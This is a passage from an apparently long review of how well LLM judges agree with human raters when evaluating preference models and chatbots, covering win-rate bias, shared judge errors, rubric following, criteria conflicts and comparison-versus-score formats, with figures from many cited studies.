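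GPT-4 did worse on the fine-tuned model, even though it agreed with people more often. Under the plain prompt, it missed 45% of the wins that people saw and 6% of the losses, which put the model's win rate 16 points too low. All six of GPT-4's win rates were below the human ones, so it consistently favoured PPO's summaries. Because of that consistency, it still ranked PPO's three opponents in the same order as people did. But it was wrong about whether DPO's win rate was above or below 50%, which was what DPO's developers most needed to know.

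### Expert judgments of research plans

GPT-4 has long been superseded, and summaries of Reddit posts are easy to read, so a harder test uses newer judges and more difficult material. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the original model to grade each plan against a rubric drawn from a published paper. Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared the trained model's plans with the original model's on 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. The comparisons took 225 hours, and the experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of their judgments.

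Three LLM judges also compared the plans. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of experts on 75.3% of goals (kappa 0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9% (kappa 0.27) and Claude Sonnet 4 on 50.0% (kappa 0.08). A majority vote of the three judges agreed on 69.2%, less than GPT-5 or Gemini alone. Always choosing the trained model would have matched 70% of the experts' individual verdicts, so Gemini's 73.9% is less impressive than it looks.

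The judges also disagreed about the size of the improvement. The trained model's win rate was 62% with GPT-5 as judge, 80% with Gemini and 52% with Claude, though the three may not have judged the same goals. A team that had used only Claude might have concluded that the training did almost nothing.

Goel and colleagues report that agreement was generally higher on objective criteria than on subjective ones. The judges agreed with experts 78% to 84% of the time on whether a plan addressed the stated requirements, and 50% to 66% of the time on whether it was clear how to carry out the plan. Much of this difference comes from lopsided verdicts. The experts favoured the trained model on requirements 77% of the time, so a judge could often agree with them by chance. GPT-5's kappa was 0.33 on both criteria. Claude agreed with the experts on requirements 78% of the time, but its kappa was −0.085,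 slightly worse than chance.

The judges were much stricter than the experts when marking whether a plan satisfied individual rubric items. When most experts thought a plan failed an item, each judge agreed at least 89% of the time, but the judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time when most experts thought it passed. The experts may have been generous, since they tended to pass items that a plan addressed imperfectly.

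A grader that is stricter than the experts may or may not preserve the difference between two systems. The published rates allow a rough check. They imply that the experts passed about 84% of items for the trained model and 78% for the original, a gap of 6 points. GPT-5 passed about 25% and 18%, a similar gap. Gemini passed about 40% for both models, so its grades did not show the improvement that the experts saw.

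### Agreement among language models

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement among LLM judges is a sign that they are right. Three people and five language models scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The team computed the correlation between pairs of raters, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

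| Quality scored | Person with person | Judge with judge | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Absence of hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

Task quality covers requirements that a rater can verify. The team classifies the other two qualities as subjective. On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less.

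If judges and people were all noisily measuring the same quality, the correlation between a judge and a person should be close to the geometric mean of the correlation between two judges and the correlation between two people. The actual correlation is lower, at 0.21 instead of 0.36 for linguistic acceptability and 0.42 instead of 0.50 for task quality. The judges therefore have something in common that people don't share, and it matters more where the criterion is harder to check. Adding judges to a panel doesn't remove this shared component. When raters had to choose the better of two answers to health questions, kappa was 0.445 among judges but 0.128 between judges and people.

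Mukherjee and colleagues also point out that the correlation depends on whether the judges are compared with individual people or with their average. For task quality, the judges' correlation was 0.418 with one person at a time and 0.519 with the average of the three people. The second figure is higher than the 0.474 between individual people, but this doesn't show that the judges outperform human raters, because an average is less noisy than any one person's scores and so easier to match. A fair test would compare both the judges and a held-out person with the same average.

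Agreement among judges may also explain why switching them often makes little difference. In the EUDAIMONIA study, replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro left the ranking of 26 chatbots almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. Yet in the second check against annotators, GPT-5.4 agreed with people only 71.7% of the time, about ten percentage points less than Claude. The ranking may be stable because the chatbots differ a great deal, or because the judges make similar mistakes.

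A small study of legal reasoning found the same pattern, but its evidence is harder to interpret. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three different prompts. Three law students and three LLM judges scored the thoroughness of each step of the analysis from 1 to 5, using the Court's own reasoning as the reference. Correlations between the LLM judges' scores and the students' average ranged from 0.16 to 0.33. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa but suited to rating scales and larger groups of raters, was 0.41 among the LLM judges and 0.09 among the students.

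Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but can't replace people. They attribute the students' low alpha to scores bunched at the top of the scale, and the students did score within one point of each other 87% of the time. But bunched scores also limit how strongly any judge's scores can correlate with the students'. If alpha is treated as an ordinary measure of reliability, even a judge that scored every analysis at its true quality would correlate at only about 0.5 with the average of these three students. Compared with that limit, the best judge's correlation of 0.33, from GPT-5.5, is a fair result.

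The students and the judges all ranked the prompt with an expert's step-by-step instructions first, the one based on the Court's official guide second and the one without guidance last. Three prompts can be ranked in only six ways, so this agreement is mild support for the judges at most.

### Agreement on leaderboards

Developers of automatic benchmarks often check whether their ranking of models matches a human ranking, usually Chatbot Arena's, instead of comparing individual verdicts with those of people. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, repeated this check for several benchmarks, using 23 models and the Arena ranking from April 2025. Each benchmark correlated less well with the Arena than its developers had reported at release.

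Among the established benchmarks, Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, had the highest rank correlation, at 0.905. MixEval, which mainly compares short answers with reference answers, reached 0.816. AlpacaEval also uses an LLM judge, and the version that corrects for its bias toward long answers reached 0.746. It gave its highest score to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which ranked 41st on the Arena. Liu and colleagues suspect that the newer models in their sample are stronger and therefore harder to tell apart. If so, a correlation reported at a benchmark's release applies to the models of that time and needs rechecking as models improve.

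Another of their results casts doubt on the method itself. IFEval uses simple programs to check whether a response followed instructions about things like format. It involves no judge and doesn't try to measure which answer people prefer, yet its rank correlation with the Arena was 0.919, higher than Arena-Hard's. The likely reason is that the 23 models ranged from one with 2 billion parameters to some of the strongest of the day, and a model that is much better at one thing is usually better at most things. Almost any sensible test would put such a group roughly in order. When two preference models steer copies of the same policy, the results are much closer in quality, so a high correlation on a leaderboard is little evidence that the judge can tell which is better.

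The human ranking also has flaws. Liu and colleagues caution that the Arena collects its data opaquely and may be biased, but they use it because nothing better is available.

### Whether people have a preference to agree with

Every comparison so far has treated the human verdict as the right answer. Drawing on six decades of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the labels used to train language models may not record a preference at all. Some respondents answer questions they have no opinion on, which survey researchers call non-attitudes. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so their answers change with the wording. Raters may also interpret a criterion differently. One takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, and both may be so consistent that repeating the question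 would never reveal the difference.

Some raters contradicted themselves. One annotator saw the same exchange three times, a user saying hello and a chatbot saying hello back, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests with nearly the same meaning, both asking for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. These cases are extreme, but 16.7% of the harm ratings on pairs of prompts with equivalent meaning differed by more than 30 points.

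Such errors don't simply average out. Less consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower. When the team removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining annotators weren't necessarily right, because someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room for inconsistency. Filtering by consistency may therefore favour severe raters whether or not their severity is justified.

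The argument has other limits. The data are ratings on a 100-point scale, and choosing the better of two responses is a simpler task. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably hold stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a preference model. But people can be inconsistent even in direct comparisons, as the repeated verdicts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed.

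Because of this instability, a judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still get a system's win rate wrong. Suppose people have a settled preference on 60 of 100 pairs, with 30 in favour of each of two systems, and choose at random on the other 40. The judge matches every settled preference and picks the new system's response on the other 40 pairs because it is longer. It then agrees with a person on 80 pairs on average, which is the same rate at which two people agree and the highest any judge could reach. But the new system's win rate is 50% according to people and 70% according to the judge, which is the largest error possible at 80% agreement.

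People have no preference on those 40 pairs, so neither answer is better by their standard, and the judge's choices add its own tendencies to the result. Human raters instead add noise, which pulls the win rate towards 50% and can make a real difference on the settled pairs look smaller than it is.

Researchers can look for pairs on which people have no real preference by showing human raters some items twice, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeats would help. They can then calculate the language model judge's agreement and win rate separately for the pairs on which people gave the same answer both times. Repeating items for the judge is no substitute, because a language model may give the same verdict every time on a pair for which people have no real preference.

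## When the judge applies other criteria than those used in training

When an LLM judge's criteria differ from those of human raters, its disagreements with them tend to favour one system, so they don't cancel out in the win rate. If human raters prefer short answers and the judge prefers detailed ones, they will disagree mainly when one answer is shorter and the other more detailed. In nearly all of those cases, the judge will favour the system that writes more.

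### Four sets of criteria

Suppose a health service wants a chatbot that answers patients briefly and cautiously. It asks people to label comparisons by those standards and trains a preference model on the labels. It then uses an LLM judge to assess whether this model steers a policy better than a generic preference model does. The evaluation depends on four sets of criteria, and any two of them can differ.

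| Criteria | Source | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the labellers | The labelling guidelines | Be brief, and be cautious where the risk is unclear |
| Learned by the preference model | The labelled comparisons | Be brief; caution only partly learned, because it rarely decided a comparison |
| Written in the judge's prompt | The researcher | Choose the more helpful, accurate and detailed answer |
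| Applied by the judge | The prompt and the judge's own training | Mostly detail |

Labellers may themselves depart from their guidelines. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) cites earlier work in which people's criteria shifted as they graded, and *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) warns that fluency, formatting or a confident tone can sway even expert raters. A preference model can learn only the criteria that its training comparisons reveal, so the choice of data decides whether it learns the intended ones. Researchers often give the judge a stock prompt instead of the labellers' guidelines, and the prompt's wording can affect the result. In the 2023 DPO study, also asking GPT-4 about concision changed which system won.

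The win rate measures what the health service wants it to measure only if the judge applies the same criteria as the labellers. Copying the guidelines into the prompt helps only as far as the judge follows them.

### How a well-trained preference model can lose

A patient asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood-pressure tablet. Response A is two sentences long and tells the patient to ask a pharmacist first. Response B explains over several paragraphs how the drugs interact, but doesn't tell the patient to check with anyone. A is more concise and cautious, and B is more detailed. Suppose the labellers and the judge agree on this but weight the three qualities differently (the numbers are invented).

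| Quality | Better response | Weight in training | Weight applied by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | B | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Concision | A | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Caution | A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Result | | A wins by 0.6 | B wins by 0.4 |

Each response's score is the sum of the weights of the qualities on which it is better. A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2 under the training weights, but A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.7 under the judge's weights. Because the weights add up to 1, A wins whenever the weight of detail is less than 0.5.

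Suppose a policy writes two responses to each of 100 prompts, and two preference models each pick one response per prompt. The first model has learned the health service's weights perfectly. The second learned from generic preference data and happens to weight the criteria as the judge does. On 60 prompts, the same response wins under both sets of weights, so both models pick it and tie. On the other 40, the responses differ as A and B do, and the models pick different ones. If a tie counts as half a win, the first model's win rate is 70% according to raters who follow the guidelines and 30% according to the judge.

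The specialized model would have had a higher win rate according to the judge if it had learned the criteria used in training less well. If it had picked the A-type response on only 20 of those 40 prompts, its win rate would have been 60% according to the raters and 40% according to the judge. A developer who relied on the judge would conclude that further training on the health service's data was making the model worse.

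An agreement check on pairs like those from the first 60 prompts would miss the problem. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of the four judges it compared favoured longer responses, a difference between judges that a single accuracy figure can hide. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that editing a rubric can change a judge's verdicts elsewhere without reducing its agreement with people on a benchmark.

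The same mismatch inflates the generic model's win rate, which is 70% with the judge but would be 30% with the intended raters for the same responses. It would also inflate the win rate of a specialized model that had learned to reward length instead of caution.

### Style and substance in the benchmarks of 2024

Something similar happened on Arena-Hard-Auto, a widely used benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of an early GPT-4. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters ranked above GPT-4. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the judge rewarding the wordy, lecturing and blandly polite answers that the model gave to everything.

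Preference training raised one such model's benchmark score from 18.0 to 40.8. On tests with known answers, its average for world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8, while its averages for following instructions and for safety rose by 1.9 and 5.0 points. The training therefore improved the model in some ways, but far less than the judge's score suggests.

To find out what the judge was rewarding, Feuer and colleagues rewrote its prompt so that it compared the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness, as well as overall. They didn't tell it which criterion mattered most. They repeated this with four judges and correlated each criterion's scores with the overall scores.

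| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations don't prove that style determined the verdicts. A judge that prefers an answer overall may score its style higher as a result, and a model with better style may also be better in other ways.

A second experiment is more informative because the team altered the model's answers and measured how much its score fell. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible without removing facts lowered it by 63%, even though conciseness was one of the criteria in the prompt. Rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Few developers would choose to penalize compression and sarcasm so much more than a factual error. The experiment covers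 one benchmark and one small judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a later judge may well penalize errors more.

### Do judges see different things or want different things?

In the ibuprofen example, the judge and the labellers see the same differences between the responses and disagree only about their importance. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges differ from one another in this way. They gave 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets to 21 judges, which ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each judge chose an overall winner for each pair. Separate prompts asked only which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, empathy, verbosity and factual accuracy. The judges answered every attribute question twice, once with the responses in each order, which took 182.7 million calls.

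The two smallest judges chose whichever response came second about 80% of the time, so the team left them out of the main comparison. Pairs of the other 19 judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose opposite winners. In one case, eight judges preferred the first of two home-workout plans and eleven preferred the second. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the first more insightful.

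Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 cases on which the judges had disagreed. The raters agreed with one another on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons. The team had picked these cases to make the differences easy to see, so they are weak evidence of how common the pattern is among people.

The 85.9% figure overstates how often judges agree on attributes, because it counts only the 22% of comparisons in which both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same in both orders. With one reading per judge instead of two, judges that chose opposite winners agreed on attributes 69.5% of the time. Over all the pairs, judges agreed no more often on attributes in single readings than on overall verdicts (76.5% against 76.7%). Agreement was also lower on some of the qualities that matter most. Across all 21 judges, those that chose opposite winners agreed on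 which response was more verbose 92.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. So judges agree on the clear differences between two responses, especially the visible ones, but often disagree about which response is right.

### Estimating a judge's weights

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute counted in each judge's overall choices. They used a logistic formula like the one for preference models, with the difference in score split into attributes:

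P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

Each d is 1 if the judge found more of that attribute in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if its answer was unclear or changed with the order of A and B. Each w is the weight of an attribute, and b accounts for a general preference for A. The team chose the weights that best predicted the judge's choices.

The average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.61. If all 19 judges had shared the same true weights, noise in the estimates would have left the correlation at about 0.94, so noise alone does not explain the differences. Fitting a judge's weights on separate halves of the data also gave similar results. The team then fitted every judge's choices to the same attribute readings, taken from the majority of judges, and the weights still differed, with an average correlation of 0.575. In this second fit, Google's Gemma-4-31B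 gave more weight to following instructions than to a correct final answer, and the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to a correct final answer.

Differences in weights only partly explain why judges disagree, because judges also read the attributes differently. The fitted formula predicted a judge's choices with 82.2% accuracy. Replacing the judge's weights with those of another judge, Qwen3.5-27B, reduced accuracy to 79.9%, and replacing the judge's attribute readings reduced it to 73.9%. Cao and colleagues caution that the two replacements are not equally large changes, so the figures don't show which difference matters more.

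Fitted weights may also misrepresent a judge's criteria because the formula adds up the attributes, while a judge may combine them differently. For example, a judge might ignore detail in any medical answer that omits a serious warning, which no fixed weight on detail can describe. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, proved that a linear fit can reverse the order of importance of two criteria when evaluators combine criteria nonlinearly and some combinations of scores are much more common than others in the data. They propose a method that assumes only that a better score on a criterion never lowers the overall score. Fitted weights are therefore better evidence that two judges differ than of exactly what either one values.

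### Fitting the weights to the intended raters

If a judge detects the relevant attributes but weights them wrongly, a researcher can keep its attribute readings and change the weights. Cao and colleagues tested this without changing the language models. They fitted new weights to the reference labels for three quarters of the pairs in each dataset and measured agreement on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

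Each dataset needs its own weights because the labels reflect different criteria. The more verbose response was preferred 79% of the time in Nectar, a dataset with AI-generated labels, but only 27% of the time in the part of Preference Proxy Evaluations that checks answers automatically. A preference model trained on Nectar could learn to favor verbose responses, which would lower its score on the second dataset even if it had learned its training data perfectly.

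The team also compared reweighting with two other ways of adapting a judge. One was fine-tuning the model itself with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. The other was a rubric listing the six attributes with the largest fitted weights. The table gives the four judges' percentage agreement with the reference labels.

| Judge | Unchanged | Rubric | Fine-tuned, 256 labels | Reweighted, 256 labels | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
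|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 66.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 68.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 73.3 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 68.1 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 72.0 |

With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges, probably because 256 overall labels are too few for a model to learn both what to notice and how to weight it. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. The rubric, which names six attributes but leaves their relative importance to the judge, helped every judge, though the team had used all the training labels to choose the attributes. Reweighting the same six attributes using the same labels beat the rubric on three judges and was 0.07 points behind on Qwen3.5-27B.

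Part of the average gain comes from one dataset, RM-Bench, in which the style of the sampled responses is almost enough to predict the label. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 3.99 points. The new weights move the judge closer to whatever the labels reward, including accidental patterns introduced when the dataset was built. A reweighted judge closely resembles the compositional preference models of 2023, which also fitted weights to a language model's ratings. If researchers fit the judge to the same labels that trained the preference model under test, both may make the same mistakes, so the judge needs new labels from the intended raters.

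### Do judges follow the criteria in their prompts?

Most researchers write the criteria into the prompt and expect the judge to apply them, rather than fitting weights. In an early test of this approach, *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2025) gave 2024 models increasingly detailed instructions and measured how well their scores correlated with human scores on eight datasets. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation was 0.414 when the prompt asked only about quality, 0.468 when it named the criterion and 0.469 when it added a full rubric describing every score. The full rubric helped more with some smaller models and with unusual criteria about how engaging a text was.

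The full rubric may have made so little difference to GPT-4 Turbo because the model did not use it, or because the model already judged qualities such as fluency in the way the rubric described. To tell which, researchers need criteria that conflict with how the model judges by default.

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, built such a test from 10,794 votes on creative and everyday questions from Chatbot Arena. The choice between responses to these questions depends heavily on taste. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the response pairs and found both responses acceptable in more than 92% of them. GPT-4o wrote two sets of criteria for each pair, one favouring each response, and a judge then had to pick the response that fitted a given set. For each pair with a clear vote, one set favoured the response the user had preferred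 and the other favoured the one the user had rejected. A judge that relied on the criteria alone should do equally well with both sets.

GPT-4.1 picked the right response 95.7% of the time when the criteria favoured the user's choice and 89.3% when they favoured the other response. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures were 95.1% and 83.3%. Both judges followed explicit criteria most of the time but leaned towards the response that people had liked. When the team replaced some of the criteria in the harder set with ones that favoured the other response, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 72.1%, measured against an expected answer that gave every criterion equal weight.

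The team also trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to apply criteria of this kind, and it scored 97.0% and 97.5% on the same two sets. The criteria evidently contained the information needed to choose correctly, even if good criteria are harder to write for a response that people rejected. The small model had the advantage of having trained on criteria written by GPT-4o in the same style, so its scores don't show that it would follow a researcher's own rubric equally well.

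Jia and colleagues used this small model as the judge to rank twelve chatbots on 522 prompts under different criteria. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first for detailed analysis and last for concise, readable answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's positions were the reverse. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.83, meaning roughly nine in ten pairs of chatbots swapped order, so readers would learn very little about these systems from a win rate reported without its criteria.

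Some judges follow their criteria much less closely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on rubrics with a title similar to that of the 2023 GPT-4 study, used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. A language model rewrote a criterion for each conversation to mean the opposite, and the judge marked the same response again. The judge was expected to reverse its verdict, but did so for only 16.8% of responses from one model and 32.2% of those from another. An unchanged verdict can be correct, since a response that never mentions doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". But such cases would have to be very common to explain results this low.

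Arbitrary details of a rubric can also change the scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) renumbered the levels of rubrics but kept each level's description, so that a low number might stand for the best answer. It then converted the scores back to the original scale and compared them with the judge's original scores. Agreement was no higher than between two identical runs in any of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and many judges' scores changed by more than random variation would explain. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria it assesses in the same prompt.

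People and language models can also apply the same words with different strictness. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), human raters placed 36.3% of the items in one dataset at level 4 or 5, while none of five judges placed more than 4.2% there.

However, *Rubrics Carry the Standard* varied both the rubric and the judge in checklist-based evaluations, and found that changing the rubric made more difference than changing the judge. This fits with the other results if checklists are easier to follow than broad criteria. An item such as "mentions the maximum daily dose" leaves much less room for taste than "helpful" does. Breaking a rubric into narrow questions may help a judge follow each one more closely, but someone still has to decide how to combine the answers.

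### When the rubric determines no winner

Many rubrics list several criteria and then ask for the better response, without any instruction for when the criteria conflict. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) call it "silent value completion" when the judge names a winner in such cases without stating the priority that its verdict depends on.

In their example, a user asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Response B recommends a single option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria: naming two options, mentioning the cost, selecting one option, and staying within twelve words. A meets the first two and B meets the last two. If the first two are weighted 0.35 each and the last two 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. Both weightings are consistent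 with the rubric, so the rubric doesn't determine the winner.

Pan and colleagues turn this into a general test. They consider every weighting that the rubric permits and find the smallest and largest lead that A can have over B. If both leads are above zero, A wins under every permitted weighting, and if both are below zero, B does. Otherwise the rubric does not determine a winner. When the permitted weights have simple limits, linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds both leads quickly.

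The ibuprofen example shows that a rubric may need only one rule about weights, rather than exact weights, to determine a winner. A's lead is 1 minus twice the weight on detail. If the rubric only lists detail, concision and caution, the weight on detail could be anything from 0 to 1, so A's lead could be anything from 1 to −1 and the winner is undetermined. Suppose the health service adds a rule that no quality may carry more than 40% of the weight. The weight on detail must then be between 0.2 and 0.4, so A leads by between 0.2 and 0.6 and wins under every permitted weighting. The judge's weight of 0.7 on detail would break this rule.

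To find out what judges do when criteria conflict, the team built TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of short answers to simple tasks such as comparing two numbers. A program checked each answer on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In 1,345 pairs, each answer beat the other on at least one criterion. In the first experiment, the judges saw the results of these checks instead of the answers, so they could not misread the answers. The team instructed the judges to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, to report any conflict as undecided, and not to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

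Six open-weight models, run without step-by-step reasoning, judged every pair without a conflict correctly. On pairs with a conflict, they sometimes broke the rule by naming a winner, at rates that ranged from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B. Many of these choices changed when the two answers swapped places. All 577 choices that stayed the same favored the answer that was better on more criteria, although the prompt had banned deciding by majority vote.

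Step-by-step reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. In a separate test, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't reveal which criterion takes priority if the rubric doesn't specify it. The team gave GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, this time with no rule for conflicts. It named a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, including 119 (29.8% of all 400) in which it did not state any premise about priorities. When the prompt contained the explicit rule, the model named no winner in any of the 400. The prompts also differed in output format, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

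The team chose these artificial pairs for their conflicts, so the percentages don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary evaluations. HUMAINE, a large collection of human comparisons on four criteria, gives some idea. In 78.0% of its 30,425 more recent comparisons, one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When the person making the comparison had an overall preference, it was for the other response only 0.9% of the time. Pan and colleagues then allowed any weighting that gave each criterion between 20% and 40%. This settled another 2.5% of the comparisons, but these results contradicted the person's overall preference 3.9% of the time. About a fifth of the comparisons remained undecided, some because the person had rated the responses equal on every criterion.

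A researcher could therefore ask the judge only to score each criterion, and combine the scores by a published rule. That would make the priorities visible, and anyone who disagreed with them could recalculate the result. It would not help if the judge scored the criteria differently from people. Pan and colleagues tested this on 23 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people had rated each pair for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In each of these pairs, the criteria conflicted, and all four people agreed on which criteria favoured which response. Under the rule to leave conflicts undecided, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid answers, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Neither model had broken the rule, because their scores showed no conflict in those answers, although four people had found one.

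People differ from one another in the same way. When Pan and colleagues applied their rule to a MultiPref rater's own scores on the three criteria, the result contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average scores of the other three raters instead, the result contradicted the choice in 28.8%. Raters may adjust their scores to match a choice they have already made, so they are probably less consistent than the first figure suggests. The second figure means that even a judge with the right priorities and scores that match those of typical raters would often contradict the person whose preference it is meant to predict.

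## When the judge is asked in another format: comparisons and scores

An LLM judge that applies the same criteria as human raters can still reach different verdicts if the researcher asks for the verdicts in another format. A rater can compare two responses side by side or score each one separately, say from 1 to 7, in which case the response with the higher score counts as preferred.

A rater who scores a response has to measure it against some idea of a good answer, while a rater who compares two responses looks for differences between them. A difference in tone too slight to change either score may decide the comparison. A preference model trained on scores therefore learns somewhat different preferences from one trained on comparisons, and a judge that works in only one format may misjudge a model trained on the other.

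### The same responses, scored and compared

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was the first systematic study of this effect in language-model training. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored responses by Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, from 1 to 7. It also compared pairs of them in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its choice changed with the order. Human raters scored and compared 500 of the same pairs. The model and the human raters had the same guidelines, which named accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers then converted the scores into preferences, so that a 5 beat a 4 and equal scores were a tie, and checked these against the direct comparisons.

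| | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) | People (500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Tie in one format only | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Comparisons and scores gave different results for almost 60% of pairs, usually because one format produced a tie. When both produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 34% of the time for people.

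The human figure partly reflects differences between people, because 13 raters did the scoring and another 13 did the comparing. The team also found that one rater's comparison matched the majority verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, where a tie on only one side counted as half a match. Counted the same way, scores and comparisons matched 63.1% of the time, so changing the format made little visible difference beyond that of changing the people. But the 63.1% figure should contain less noise, because it combines three raters on each side. Differences between people can't explain why GPT-3.5 disagreed with itself, and GPT-4 disagreed with itself on 50% of pairs in a smaller test.

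Bansal and colleagues also collected scores for two responses shown together. On 58% of 500 pairs, these scores implied a different preference from the scores given to each response separately. Seeing the alternative may therefore matter as much as whether the rater gives a score or makes a choice.

### How the format can decide the winner

The team next trained one preference model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. Each model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions, and raters judged the picks against responses from OpenAI's DaVinci-003. When people compared the responses, the score-trained model's picks won 39.2% of the time and the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1%. When people scored the responses, the two models did almost equally well.

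The table shows how far the comparison-trained model led in this experiment and three variations, in percentage points of win rate.

| Evaluation | Judged by comparison | Judged by score |
|---|---|---|
| People, best-of-64 | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-3.5, best-of-64, smaller preference models | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| The same, with the training scores converted to comparisons | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| GPT-3.5, policies fine-tuned on the picks | +1.3 | −1.0 |

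In every row, the preference model trained in the format used for evaluation does better. With 553 instructions, gaps of about a point could easily be chance, so the human results show that the comparison-trained model's lead disappears under scoring, and only the GPT-3.5 results show a clear reversal. Models trained on scores normally learn to predict a number, while models trained on comparisons learn to predict a choice. In the third row, both learned to predict choices and the reversal remained, so that difference can't explain it and the labels themselves must differ.

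GPT-3.5 supplied all the training labels and also judged the results in the last three rows. The preference models may have learned quirks that GPT-3.5 shows in only one format, which would help explain why the reversal was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge than when people were.

### What comparisons exaggerate

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether judges are more vulnerable to distractor features when comparing responses than when scoring them individually. Distractor features are qualities that appeal to a judge but are irrelevant to the criterion it should apply. They studied assertiveness, wordiness and flattery.

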